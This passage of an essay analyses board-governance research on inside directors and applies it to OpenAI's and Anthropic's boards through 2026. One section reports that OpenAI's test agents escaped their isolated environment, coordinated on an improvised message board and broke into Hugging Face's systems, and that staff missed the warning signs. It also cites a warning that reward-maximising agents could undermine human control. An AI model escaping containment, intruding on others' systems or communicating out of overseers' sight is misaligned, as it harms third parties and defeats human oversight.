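A board may keep a failing chief executive because it has no one to replace them. In *CEOs Under Fire*, Mobbs (2013) found that inside directors who also sat on other companies' boards were more likely than other inside directors to become chief executive. When a board included such a director, the chief executive's forced departure depended more closely on accounting performance, and the chief executive's pay depended more closely on the share price. The results held after he accounted for companies' choice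 of talented insiders.

A board that responds more strongly to poor performance does not necessarily dismiss more chief executives. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bad year raises a chief executive's risk of dismissal from 2% to 4% at one company and from 2% to 8% at another. The second board is more responsive, but it may still dismiss fewer chief executives if bad years are rarer there.

Mobbs and Raheja (2008), in *Internal Managerial Promotions*, found the opposite pattern at companies that had already picked an heir. Dismissal of the chief executive depended less on performance there than at companies where several managers competed for the job. The two results are compatible if the pressure on a chief executive comes from rivals the board could appoint immediately, and an agreed heir is content to wait. Selection may also explain part of the difference, since companies tended to name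 an heir when they had few outside candidates, and a lack of alternatives also makes a board slower to dismiss its chief executive.

Neither result fits Sutskever well, because he showed little sign of wanting Altman's job.

An inside director may also be useful after the chief executive leaves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Non-CEO Inside Directors Add Value After an Unplanned CEO Exit* (2018) suggests that inside directors' knowledge of the company should help most when the board hires an outsider, who needs someone to explain how the company works. But an inside director who knows the research may not know the rest of the company, as Sutskever showed when he misjudged the staff's mood.

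*Is an Outside Chair Always Better?* (Mobbs, 2015) extends this reasoning to boards chaired by an insider other than the chief executive. Such boards were more common where company-specific knowledge mattered more, and in those companies they were associated with higher market values and better operating performance. Forced departures of chief executives again followed performance more closely if the inside chair was a skilled executive. These findings are a reason to doubt that an outside chair is always best, but because companies choose their chairs too, they are only weak evidence for preferring an inside one.

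### Companies that depend on research

The oldest of these findings, from Baysinger, Kosnik and Turk (1991), is that American companies with a larger share of insiders on the board invested more in research and development. Perhaps insiders understand long projects and protect them from impatient outsiders. Companies that depend on research may equally well want researchers on the board. The correlation also doesn't show whether the money was well used, since a head of research who votes for a larger research budget could produce it either way.

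In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) measured company value using Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. Among research-intensive companies, Q rose with the fraction of insiders on the board. The researchers took this as a challenge to the belief that limiting management's board seats necessarily makes companies more valuable.

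They also reported some evidence that research-intensive companies have more insiders on their boards, as one would expect if insiders are useful there. This finding is shaky, because Masulis and Mobbs cite the same paper for the opposite relationship. In their own data, ordinary insiders were less common at companies that spent more on research, and only insiders with seats on other companies' boards were more common.

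Masulis and Mobbs did confirm the result on value. In the quarter of companies that spent most on research relative to their assets, those with either kind of insider tended to have higher market values, though the difference was much larger for insiders who also sat on other companies' boards. This is the only setting in which they found a clear benefit from ordinary insiders, and it is the one closest to an AI lab. But the selection problem is also worst here, because investors value a research company largely on hopes for its future. If a board gives its best scientists seats because of those hopes, the seats will appear to have raised the company's value.

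*Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) is better protected against that problem because it uses the regulatory changes of the early 2000s. Companies that moved to independent boards later took out more patents, and their patents received more citations in total. One would expect the opposite if outside directors stifled research.

The companies also shifted toward familiar, crowded areas of technology, and most of the extra citations went to incremental patents in the middle of the citation range. The numbers of uncited patents and very influential patents did not grow, though companies taking bigger risks would have had more of both. Independent boards seem to have got more output from their researchers without getting more breakthroughs.

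Patents are a poor measure of what an AI lab does, since labs publish some discoveries and keep others secret. But directors who cannot judge research themselves may still reward whatever they can count, and a lab's researchers could respond by raising benchmark scores at the expense of work with less certain results.

Boards may affect research partly through pay. *Managerial conservatism, board independence and corporate innovation*, which also used the 2002 law, found that more independent boards paid managers more in equity, especially stock options. Options gain value when the share price rises but can never be worth less than zero, so they encourage managers to take risks. An ordinary company may want its managers to do so, but a lab whose risks fall partly on the public should be warier.

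Asensio-López, Cabeza-García and González-Álvarez, in *Corporate governance and innovation*, reviewed the wider literature on how boards and owners affect innovation and found no consensus. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, such as research budgets, patent counts and market values, and an inside director could raise one of these while lowering another.

### When the chief executive is the only employee on the board

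On a lone-insider board, the chief executive is the only director who is also an employee of the company. Such boards were rare before 1990, but by 2017 more than half of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, had one. Stock exchanges required only a majority of independent directors, but many companies went further and removed every insider except the chief executive.

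In *Home Alone*, Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues (2017) compared lone-insider boards, where the chief executive is the only employee, with boards that had at least one other employee. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2014 and used two-stage least squares to address selection. Harbert College of Business, where two of the researchers work, reported in *Research reveals interesting take on lone-insider boards* (2017) that chief executives on lone-insider boards received 82% more pay. The gap between their pay and their senior colleagues' pay was $2.99 million wider.

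Lone-insider companies were also 27% more likely to commit financial misconduct, which Zorn and colleagues measured by material corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors. This difference is relative, so if 5 in 100 companies with several insiders had to make such a correction, a little over 6 in 100 lone-insider companies would. Return on assets was 10% lower, also in relative terms (for example, 4.5% instead of 5%).

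Their explanation is that outside directors lose a source of information that the chief executive does not filter, and a chance to observe possible successors. Scrutiny from stock analysts and large institutional shareholders partly made up for this. Posner (2017), writing on a blog about public companies, points out that this scrutiny reduced the effects on excess pay and company performance but not on the pay gap or misconduct.

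It is hard to believe that removing one colleague from a board could change pay by that much. Large and prominent companies pay more and also face the most pressure to have independent boards. Unless the instruments remove all the influence of size and prominence, the estimate would exaggerate the harm. The misconduct finding is more modest and more plausible, but it counts only misconduct that came to light.

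These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Masulis and Mobbs. Nine in ten of the insiders in that earlier study had no seat on another company's board, and they seemed to contribute little except at research-intensive companies, so it is unclear why removing them would do so much damage. The dates may explain the difference, because after 2002 companies dropped ordinary insiders much faster than those with outside seats. The insiders who remained in Zorn and colleagues' sample may therefore have been better than average. In that case, their study shows the value of insiders whom companies chose to keep, and a board that appointed just any employee should expect a smaller benefit.

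### Executives who were there before the chief executive

Executives can be independent of the chief executive without sitting on the board. Landier, Sauvagnat, Sraer and Thesmar (2013) counted top executives as independent if they had joined the company before the current chief executive took office. Companies with a smaller share of such executives made lower profits, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. Both results held after the researchers controlled for the board's independence, which suggests that resistance from subordinates has benefits that outside directors do not provide.

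Here, too, the link may partly reflect circumstances. A chief executive who arrives to rescue a failing company often replaces the management team, so a low share of long-serving executives can be a result of the company's trouble. The listing rules also seem to have weakened this restraint, because chief executives who had to accept an independent board appear to have responded by surrounding themselves with executives they had appointed or already knew.

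In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen called directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. As the co-opted share of the board rose, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, their pay increased without becoming more closely tied to results, and investment rose. A director can therefore pass every formal test of independence and still feel some loyalty to the chief executive.

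Co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, may help companies innovate. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that each additional co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company, and that formally independent directors accounted for most of this association. The finding fits Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards. It could also mean that chief executives of inventive companies stay in office longer and so have time to appoint more directors.

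A test based on dates can be crude, as OpenAI's board shows. Sutskever and Brockman had both been at OpenAI before Altman became chief executive of its for-profit arm in 2019, so both would count as independent executives. Yet Sutskever voted to remove Altman, while Brockman resigned in protest at the removal. Of the five directors who served with Altman in November 2023, only Helen Toner had joined the board after he became chief executive. By this test the board was hardly co-opted, and it did dismiss him. But Altman had been a director since the early days and had a vote when the board elected most of the others.

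### How far the findings apply to a private AI lab

The idea that insiders are more useful when they depend less on the chief executive seems the most likely to apply to AI labs. The work on outside board seats, the comparison of former employees with replacement directors, and the study of executives who predate their boss mostly support it. Each has weaknesses, but they use different data. A lab that wants its chief scientist to be candid with the board therefore has reason to limit the chief executive's power over the scientist's job and unvested shares.

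None of the main results is about scientists. In Masulis and Mobbs' sample, the insiders who also sat on other companies' boards were disproportionately presidents, chief operating officers and chief financial officers. Companies with such insiders overstated their earnings less often, possibly because a chief financial officer on the board knows whether the accounts are right. Outside auditors also check those accounts against detailed rules, while a lab's safety evaluations often have no comparable standard or outside check.

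The boards also differ in size and make-up. The typical board in that sample had about nine seats, and since 2003 most listed companies have needed a majority of independent directors. On such a board, one more insider brings information but can rarely decide a vote. On a board of five, an added insider would hold a sixth of the votes. Masulis and Mobbs found a significant benefit only from the first insider who also had a seat on another company's board, not from the second or third. Their results don't support a board on which half the directors are employees, as was the case at OpenAI in the summer of 2023.

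Having only one insider on the board could do more or less harm at a private lab than the studies found at public companies. Private companies have no stock analysts following their shares and publish much less about their finances, so two of the checks that reduced the effects in Zorn and colleagues' study are weak or missing. But a few large investors or a partner such as Microsoft may watch a lab more closely than any analyst could. Both points apply to OpenAI, whose chief executive is now the only employee on its board, and averages across S&P 1500 companies can't show which matters more.

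The largest gap in this research concerns the labs' public mission, because market value, profit and patents all measure benefits to a company and its owners. If an inside director at a research-intensive company persuades the board to release a product sooner, the share price may rise and the director will appear to have added value, even if the release harms the public. Researchers can sometimes measure harm to other people. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post on employee safety describes a study that used the 2003 listing rules to examine workplace injuries. Employers record injuries in a fairly standard way, but there is no similar count of the harm done by AI models or of the releases that a board wisely delayed.

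The results on dismissal have the same limitation. Mobbs showed that boards with a credible successor respond more strongly to poor accounting performance, but OpenAI's directors removed Altman over a loss of trust, while the company's value was rising fast. A board with a public mission would have to define failure in advance, for example as releasing a model without a required safety review, before anyone could test whether having a chief scientist as a director makes the board more likely to act.

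## OpenAI since 2023: the chief executive as the only employee on the board

Since the dispute of November 2023, OpenAI has filled its board almost entirely with outsiders. Sam Altman, who regained his seat in March 2024 after WilmerHale finished its review, is the only employee on the board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, listed ten directors in September 2026. The list did not include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, or Greg Brockman, the president. Paul Christiano joined that month as the eleventh director, and as of December 2026 OpenAI is not known to have changed the board since.

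With all eleven directors present, a motion needs six votes, so it can pass even if Altman and four of the ten outside directors oppose it. Unlike Ilya Sutskever in 2023, a chief scientist with doubts about the chief executive could now present the evidence and leave the vote to others. But Altman is the only director who sees the research from the inside, and on safety the board relies mainly on one committee to make up for that.

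### A safety committee with a majority of employees

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after disbanding the Superalignment team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) lists nine members. Four were directors: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, board chair Bret Taylor, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. The other five worked for Altman and, according to OpenAI, were Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security.

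Six of the committee's nine members were therefore employees, and their first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's processes and safeguards. The head of security helped judge the company's security alongside his boss. Members were reviewing their own work, although the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where outsiders had a large majority. The review needed people who knew the systems, but a committee of outside directors could have questioned the five non-director employees as witnesses instead of including them as members.

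In August 2024 Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee. OpenAI described him as a "technical director". His research covers AI safety and model robustness, and his appointment gave the board an expert who did not work for Altman.

The committee, made up mostly of employees, reported in September and recommended independent oversight of safety, among other things. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the new members would be Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman was no longer on the committee. Taylor and all five members of staff were also off it.

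### Power over releases

Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before each major release. The committee and the full board can then delay the release until OpenAI has dealt with their concerns. The committee also approves the framework that sets launch criteria and receives reports on models after release.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) says the committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, says the committee has the final say on new models, including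 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026.

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up other releases and it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power. The public does not know which models were delayed or for how long, so it is harder to say how much the delays affected OpenAI. The lack of pushback may mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily tolerate.

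### How the committee learns what is happening

Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, but did not say whether managers would be present. The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

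A handful of part-time directors would need help to make full use of these rights. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee could borrow staff from the company, but they would return to working for Altman afterwards and might be as cautious as any other subordinate.

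A failure in the summer of 2026 shows what the committee might miss. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed in May that agents were communicating on an improvised message board, but nobody grasped the significance. On June 27, employees linked suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

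Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. A board seat for Pachocki would have helped only if he had known about the message board and understood what it meant, and the people closest to it did not understand it. As head of research, he would also have had a reason to think the tests were under control. The episode is a stronger argument for giving the committee its own investigators than for adding the chief scientist to the board.

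The committee also depends on researchers being willing to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking to the press and said they had tried to follow company policy in their contacts with outsiders. Balesni had discussed some of his work with board members, so at least some information had been reaching directors informally.

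The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers had their reputations to defend. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, the remaining researchers may conclude that talking to a director is risky. Sutskever's seat in 2023 gave staff a way to bring complaints to the board without going through management, and a committee of outsiders has to provide another.

Outside assessors may become another source of information for the committee. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors' careers do not depend on Altman. They would be most useful to the committee if they reported to it directly rather than through management.

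### What the attorneys general required

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, had pressed the company, it proposed a different structure, in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object. Several of their conditions concern the two boards:

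- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore the stockholders' financial interests.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and managers. It also excludes anyone whose ties could compromise their judgement, but the company's own board decides who that is.
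- Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have a second director who does not sit on the company's board.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

Attorney General Jennings wanted to prevent the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure that the deal treated it fairly, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California secured similar promises on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

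None of these conditions bars a chief scientist from the board. The company's board has nine members, so five independent directors would satisfy the rule and leave room for four employees. OpenAI keeps Pachocki off the board by choice. The California memorandum doesn't require the safety committee's ordinary members to be independent, so OpenAI could in principle put an employee back on it.

### Nine people on both boards

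The table lists the nonprofit's eleven directors. The safety committee's membership is as OpenAI announced it in 2024, with Christiano added. The information on business ties comes from Not For Private Gain, whose list predates Christiano's appointment.

| Director | Company board | Safety committee | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
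| Paul Christiano | Observer | Yes | Not assessed |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | Chair | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | His firm is a partner in an AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Bret Taylor | Yes | No | Runs Sierra, which builds on OpenAI's models |
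| David Vélez | Yes | No | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No | Runs BNY, a customer |

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors make up the company's entire board. The nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company, appoint its directors and replace them if they fail. But removing the company's whole board requires six votes, and only two of the nonprofit's directors don't sit on that board, so at least four directors would have to vote to remove themselves.

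Critics therefore argue that OpenAI has replaced the conflict of 2023, when a chief scientist judged his own boss, with a new one, in which nine directors of a charity judge their own conduct as directors of a business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics issued a year after the restructuring, calls it unrealistic to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profits. The overlap extends to the safety committee, where three of the five members are also company directors and can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

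OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the company chose overlapping boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep its mission and commercial success moving together. This reasoning has some merit, because two separate boards could issue contradictory instructions, and a nonprofit board with no members in common with the company's would know even less about the business it controls. The attorneys general also partly addressed the objection to overlapping boards by requiring company directors to consider only the mission on safety matters, which gives a director the same duty in both roles on those matters.

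The difference between the two duties depends on what counts as a safety matter. Suppose the company's board considers a budget that moves processors from monitoring AI agents to serving customers. If this is a safety decision, the directors may consider only the mission, but if it is an ordinary budget decision, they may also consider profits. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two, and the same nine people would decide on both boards.

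Even completely separate boards would have a financial conflict, because the nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. A director who serves only the nonprofit gets none of that money personally, but the charity will have more to spend if the company's shares rise. The training for directors on both boards is a weak remedy, partly because the for-profit company's compliance officer helps provide it.

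### Two bankers before a share sale

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, a large custody bank. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. Taylor said the two men's experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

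Neither man works for Altman, and both know what regulators and investors expect of a large company. But their appointments added two more directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, when OpenAI had three months left to find a director who would sit only on the nonprofit's. Both men also run companies that buy OpenAI's products. That could make them fail an independence test such as Nasdaq's, depending on how much their companies pay OpenAI, which is not public.

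Recusal can deal with a conflict over a particular contract. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Altman and D'Angelo could leave decisions about such a contract to the other directors. Recusal is less practical for decisions that affect every customer or supplier, such as when to release a model.

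### Paul Christiano as a test case

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

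His appointment comes close to having a former chief scientist as a director. He left five years ago, long enough to pass Nasdaq's employment test. Altman cannot cut his budget or promote a rival over him. If he kept any OpenAI shares from his time as an employee, they could create a bigger conflict of interest than his former job.

Christiano's inside knowledge of OpenAI is five years old, but he has kept up with the field by evaluating advanced models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor. He also has to review some of his own work, since labs still use the training method he helped develop, but there is little sign that he is protecting it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic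 loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called these figures subjective.

He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. An employee could hardly say that about their own company on the day they joined its board. He added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

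The government role creates a different conflict. Axios referred to it in the past tense, but the Foundation's announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser, and TechCrunch reported that he would continue. Whether he still held the post in December is unclear. The Foundation said that, as an adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal is workable because the tasks it covers can be defined, but they include the kind of work he had been doing for the government, so his agency loses his help in evaluating models. He still participates fully as a director of OpenAI. He may also know confidential information about rival labs' models that he cannot share with OpenAI's board.

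Some critics doubt that a former insider can be independent. In a comment on the forum LessWrong under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one commenter argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The worry is that a director who values his place at the company will soften his public statements. A test based on employment cannot detect this, though his opening statement is some evidence against it.

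Christiano's appointment also raised the question of whether OpenAI had met the attorneys general's terms. Delaware required the nonprofit to have two directors who did not serve on the company's board, and he is the second. In its memorandum, California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Read strictly, this meant that an existing director should give up a company seat, as OpenAI had said would happen. But "current" could also mean current at the deadline, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement. Moving an existing director would have barely reduced the overlap, leaving eight of ten directors on both boards instead of nine of eleven.

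### Do the costs of a lone insider apply?

One explanation for the problems of lone-insider boards is that outside directors depend too heavily on the chief executive for information. Kolter and Christiano reduce this dependence in safety research, because they can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one and know what else to ask for. They can help less with OpenAI's business dealings. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. A second executive on the board could tell the outside directors whether OpenAI needed a particular supplier's chips or power.

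The other explanation, that the board sees too little of possible successors, probably does apply. Directors who see Pachocki and Brockman mainly at presentations will find it hard to judge how either would run the company. If the present board knows its executives only through Altman, it could misjudge an interim chief executive, as the old board misjudged Mira Murati.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware partly replace the outside scrutiny that listed companies get from stock analysts. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and Delaware's is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. If the company sold shares to the public, analysts would scrutinize it too, but they would mostly ask about profits, while the attorneys general are there to protect the charitable mission.

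The board may also be more beholden to Altman than the one that dismissed him. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said in 2025 that the nonprofit's directors "largely defer to Altman". Economists class directors as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. All ten outside directors except D'Angelo meet that test. In November 2023, only one of the five directors other than Altman did. The test is crude, though, because it treats all nine as Altman's allies, including Kolter, whose committee has delayed releases, and Christiano, who criticised OpenAI as he joined.

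OpenAI could get much of what a second insider on its board would provide without adding one. The outside directors could regularly meet Pachocki and other executives without Altman present, and the safety committee could have investigators who report only to it.

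## Anthropic: researchers who help choose the directors

Anthropic has no chief scientist on its board, but several of its most senior researchers help elect three of the seven directors through a single share that seven co-founders control together. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. The founders' share dates from November 2026, when Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and listed on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026).

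### The board after the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors and leaves the rest to a general stockholder vote. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the final prospectus in November kept that division, with four seats for the trust and three for the general vote. The final prospectus also requires a further approval for one of the trust's four seats. The front page of the October filing does not mention this condition, but that page is only a summary, so the condition may not be new.

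The table starts from the list of directors as of October 7 in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, who presumably now has the third general seat.

| Director | Who fills the seat | Employee | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | General vote | Yes, chief executive | Member of the founders' company |
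| Daniela Amodei | General vote | Yes, president | Chairs the board; member of the founders' company |
| Yasmin Razavi | General vote | No | Investor at Spark Capital |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | No | Lead independent director; co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | No | Safety and risk committee; former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | No | Safety and risk committee; chief executive of Novartis |
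| Vacant on October 7 | Trust | | |

The vacant seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that directors chosen by the trust were a majority. When the business ethicist Ewan Kingston considered whether the trust really elects a majority, he answered "Kinda". After Kreps left, the trust's directors had three votes out of six. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could prevail against all three on ordinary business. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tie would have defeated the motion. It is unclear whether the trust has since filled the seat.

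Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the board has a director who understands the science, but he is the person the board most needs to judge. His sister Daniela works for him as president and chairs the board that can dismiss him. She has the same conflict as a chief scientist with a board seat, plus a family tie. The outside directors can hardly rely on her for the unfiltered information that another insider might give them.

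According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, she also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Anthropic can allow because it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. As lead independent director, Hastings may be able to offset some of her influence by regularly meeting the other outside directors without the two siblings.

No Anthropic employees sit on the safety and risk committee, and the trust chose its two known members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience from running a drug company, which has to satisfy regulators before it can sell a product. But unlike the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, neither man is an AI researcher, so they will need technical help from people who do not work for Dario Amodei.

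### Who chooses the trust's directors

The trust elects its directors through one share of Class T stock, which has no economic rights and never expires. The trust has five seats, and its four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

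Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner reports that they must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei can therefore learn whom the trustees want before they appoint anyone, though the right to notice does not let her block an appointment.

The trustees influence Anthropic mainly through the directors they pick. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the October filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter before the listing did require Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to object, and replace any who refused.

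Anthropic's filing describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but a trustee with no shares could still have a reason to please management, such as the hope of a job. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for such a job depends on the chief executive much as an employee does, and a waiting period of a few years before trustees could join the company would remove most of the temptation.

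The filing also says the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety. None of the four trustees made their career in that field, although Stubbs can judge scientific evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, because its members are well placed to pick independent directors but would struggle to tell whether those directors had accepted a weak safety evaluation.

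### What the founders' share can decide

The founders' share is the only share of Class F stock. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The Founder LLC holds the share, and its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Kaplan has been Anthropic's chief science officer, Olah has led its research on the inner workings of AI models, and Brown and McCandlish have held senior technical posts. Clark has worked mostly in policy.

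With this share, the founders can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide whether stockholder proposals pass. Under Delaware law, stockholders also vote on most mergers and changes to the charter. The share gives the founders no say over the trust's four directors and does not let them dismiss the chief executive or overrule the board on a release.

A majority of the LLC's members decides how it votes, so any four of the seven control the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah could therefore outvote the Amodeis and Clark. None of the four has a board seat, and all have worked under Dario Amodei. They could normally use the share's majority to remove him as a director, but he would remain chief executive until the board decided otherwise. Conversely, the board could dismiss him as chief executive but could not take away his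 board seat if four founders wanted him to keep it.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A, the ordinary voting stock. When all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has a majority, so this rule matters mainly when a founder abstains or has left.

The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, so outside investors will not be able to take over all the general seats in a single year.

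The founders can also name successors in order of preference and keep the names confidential (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but he is not in the LLC. Being a senior researcher is therefore not enough to get a vote on the Class F share, and the public may not know who is next in line for one.

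### Electing a director

Suppose Razavi leaves and two candidates compete for her seat. The nominating committee backs the first candidate, and a group of pension funds backs the second. Four founders prefer the first, and three prefer the second.

The LLC casts all its votes for the first candidate, who would win 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A stockholder voted for the second. Four people could therefore outvote their three co-founders and every public stockholder combined.

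Now suppose one of the four abstains, leaving the founders tied three to three. If 60% of the Class A votes go to the second candidate, the LLC's votes split the same way, and that candidate wins 60% to 40%, the same result as without the founders' share.

| How the founders vote | Class A vote for the second candidate | Total for the second candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 for the first | 60% | 29.9% | First |
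| 4–3 for the first | 100% | 49.9% | First |
| 3–3, one abstains | 60% | 60% | Second |

Buyers in the offering have even less influence than these figures would imply, because founders, employees and earlier investors also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of Anthropic, which would make the total roughly 17 billion. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N stock, which has no general vote. That leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The 1.127 billion sold in the offering would then be about a tenth of the class, and their buyers would have about 5% of the general vote.

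By the same rough calculation, the founders' Class A shares, about 240 million each, add about seven percentage points to the 50.1%. Anthropic tells investors that they generally cannot affect an election "regardless of how they vote". Even if the founders were deadlocked, public stockholders could win at most three of the seven seats.

### How this differs from a chief scientist's seat

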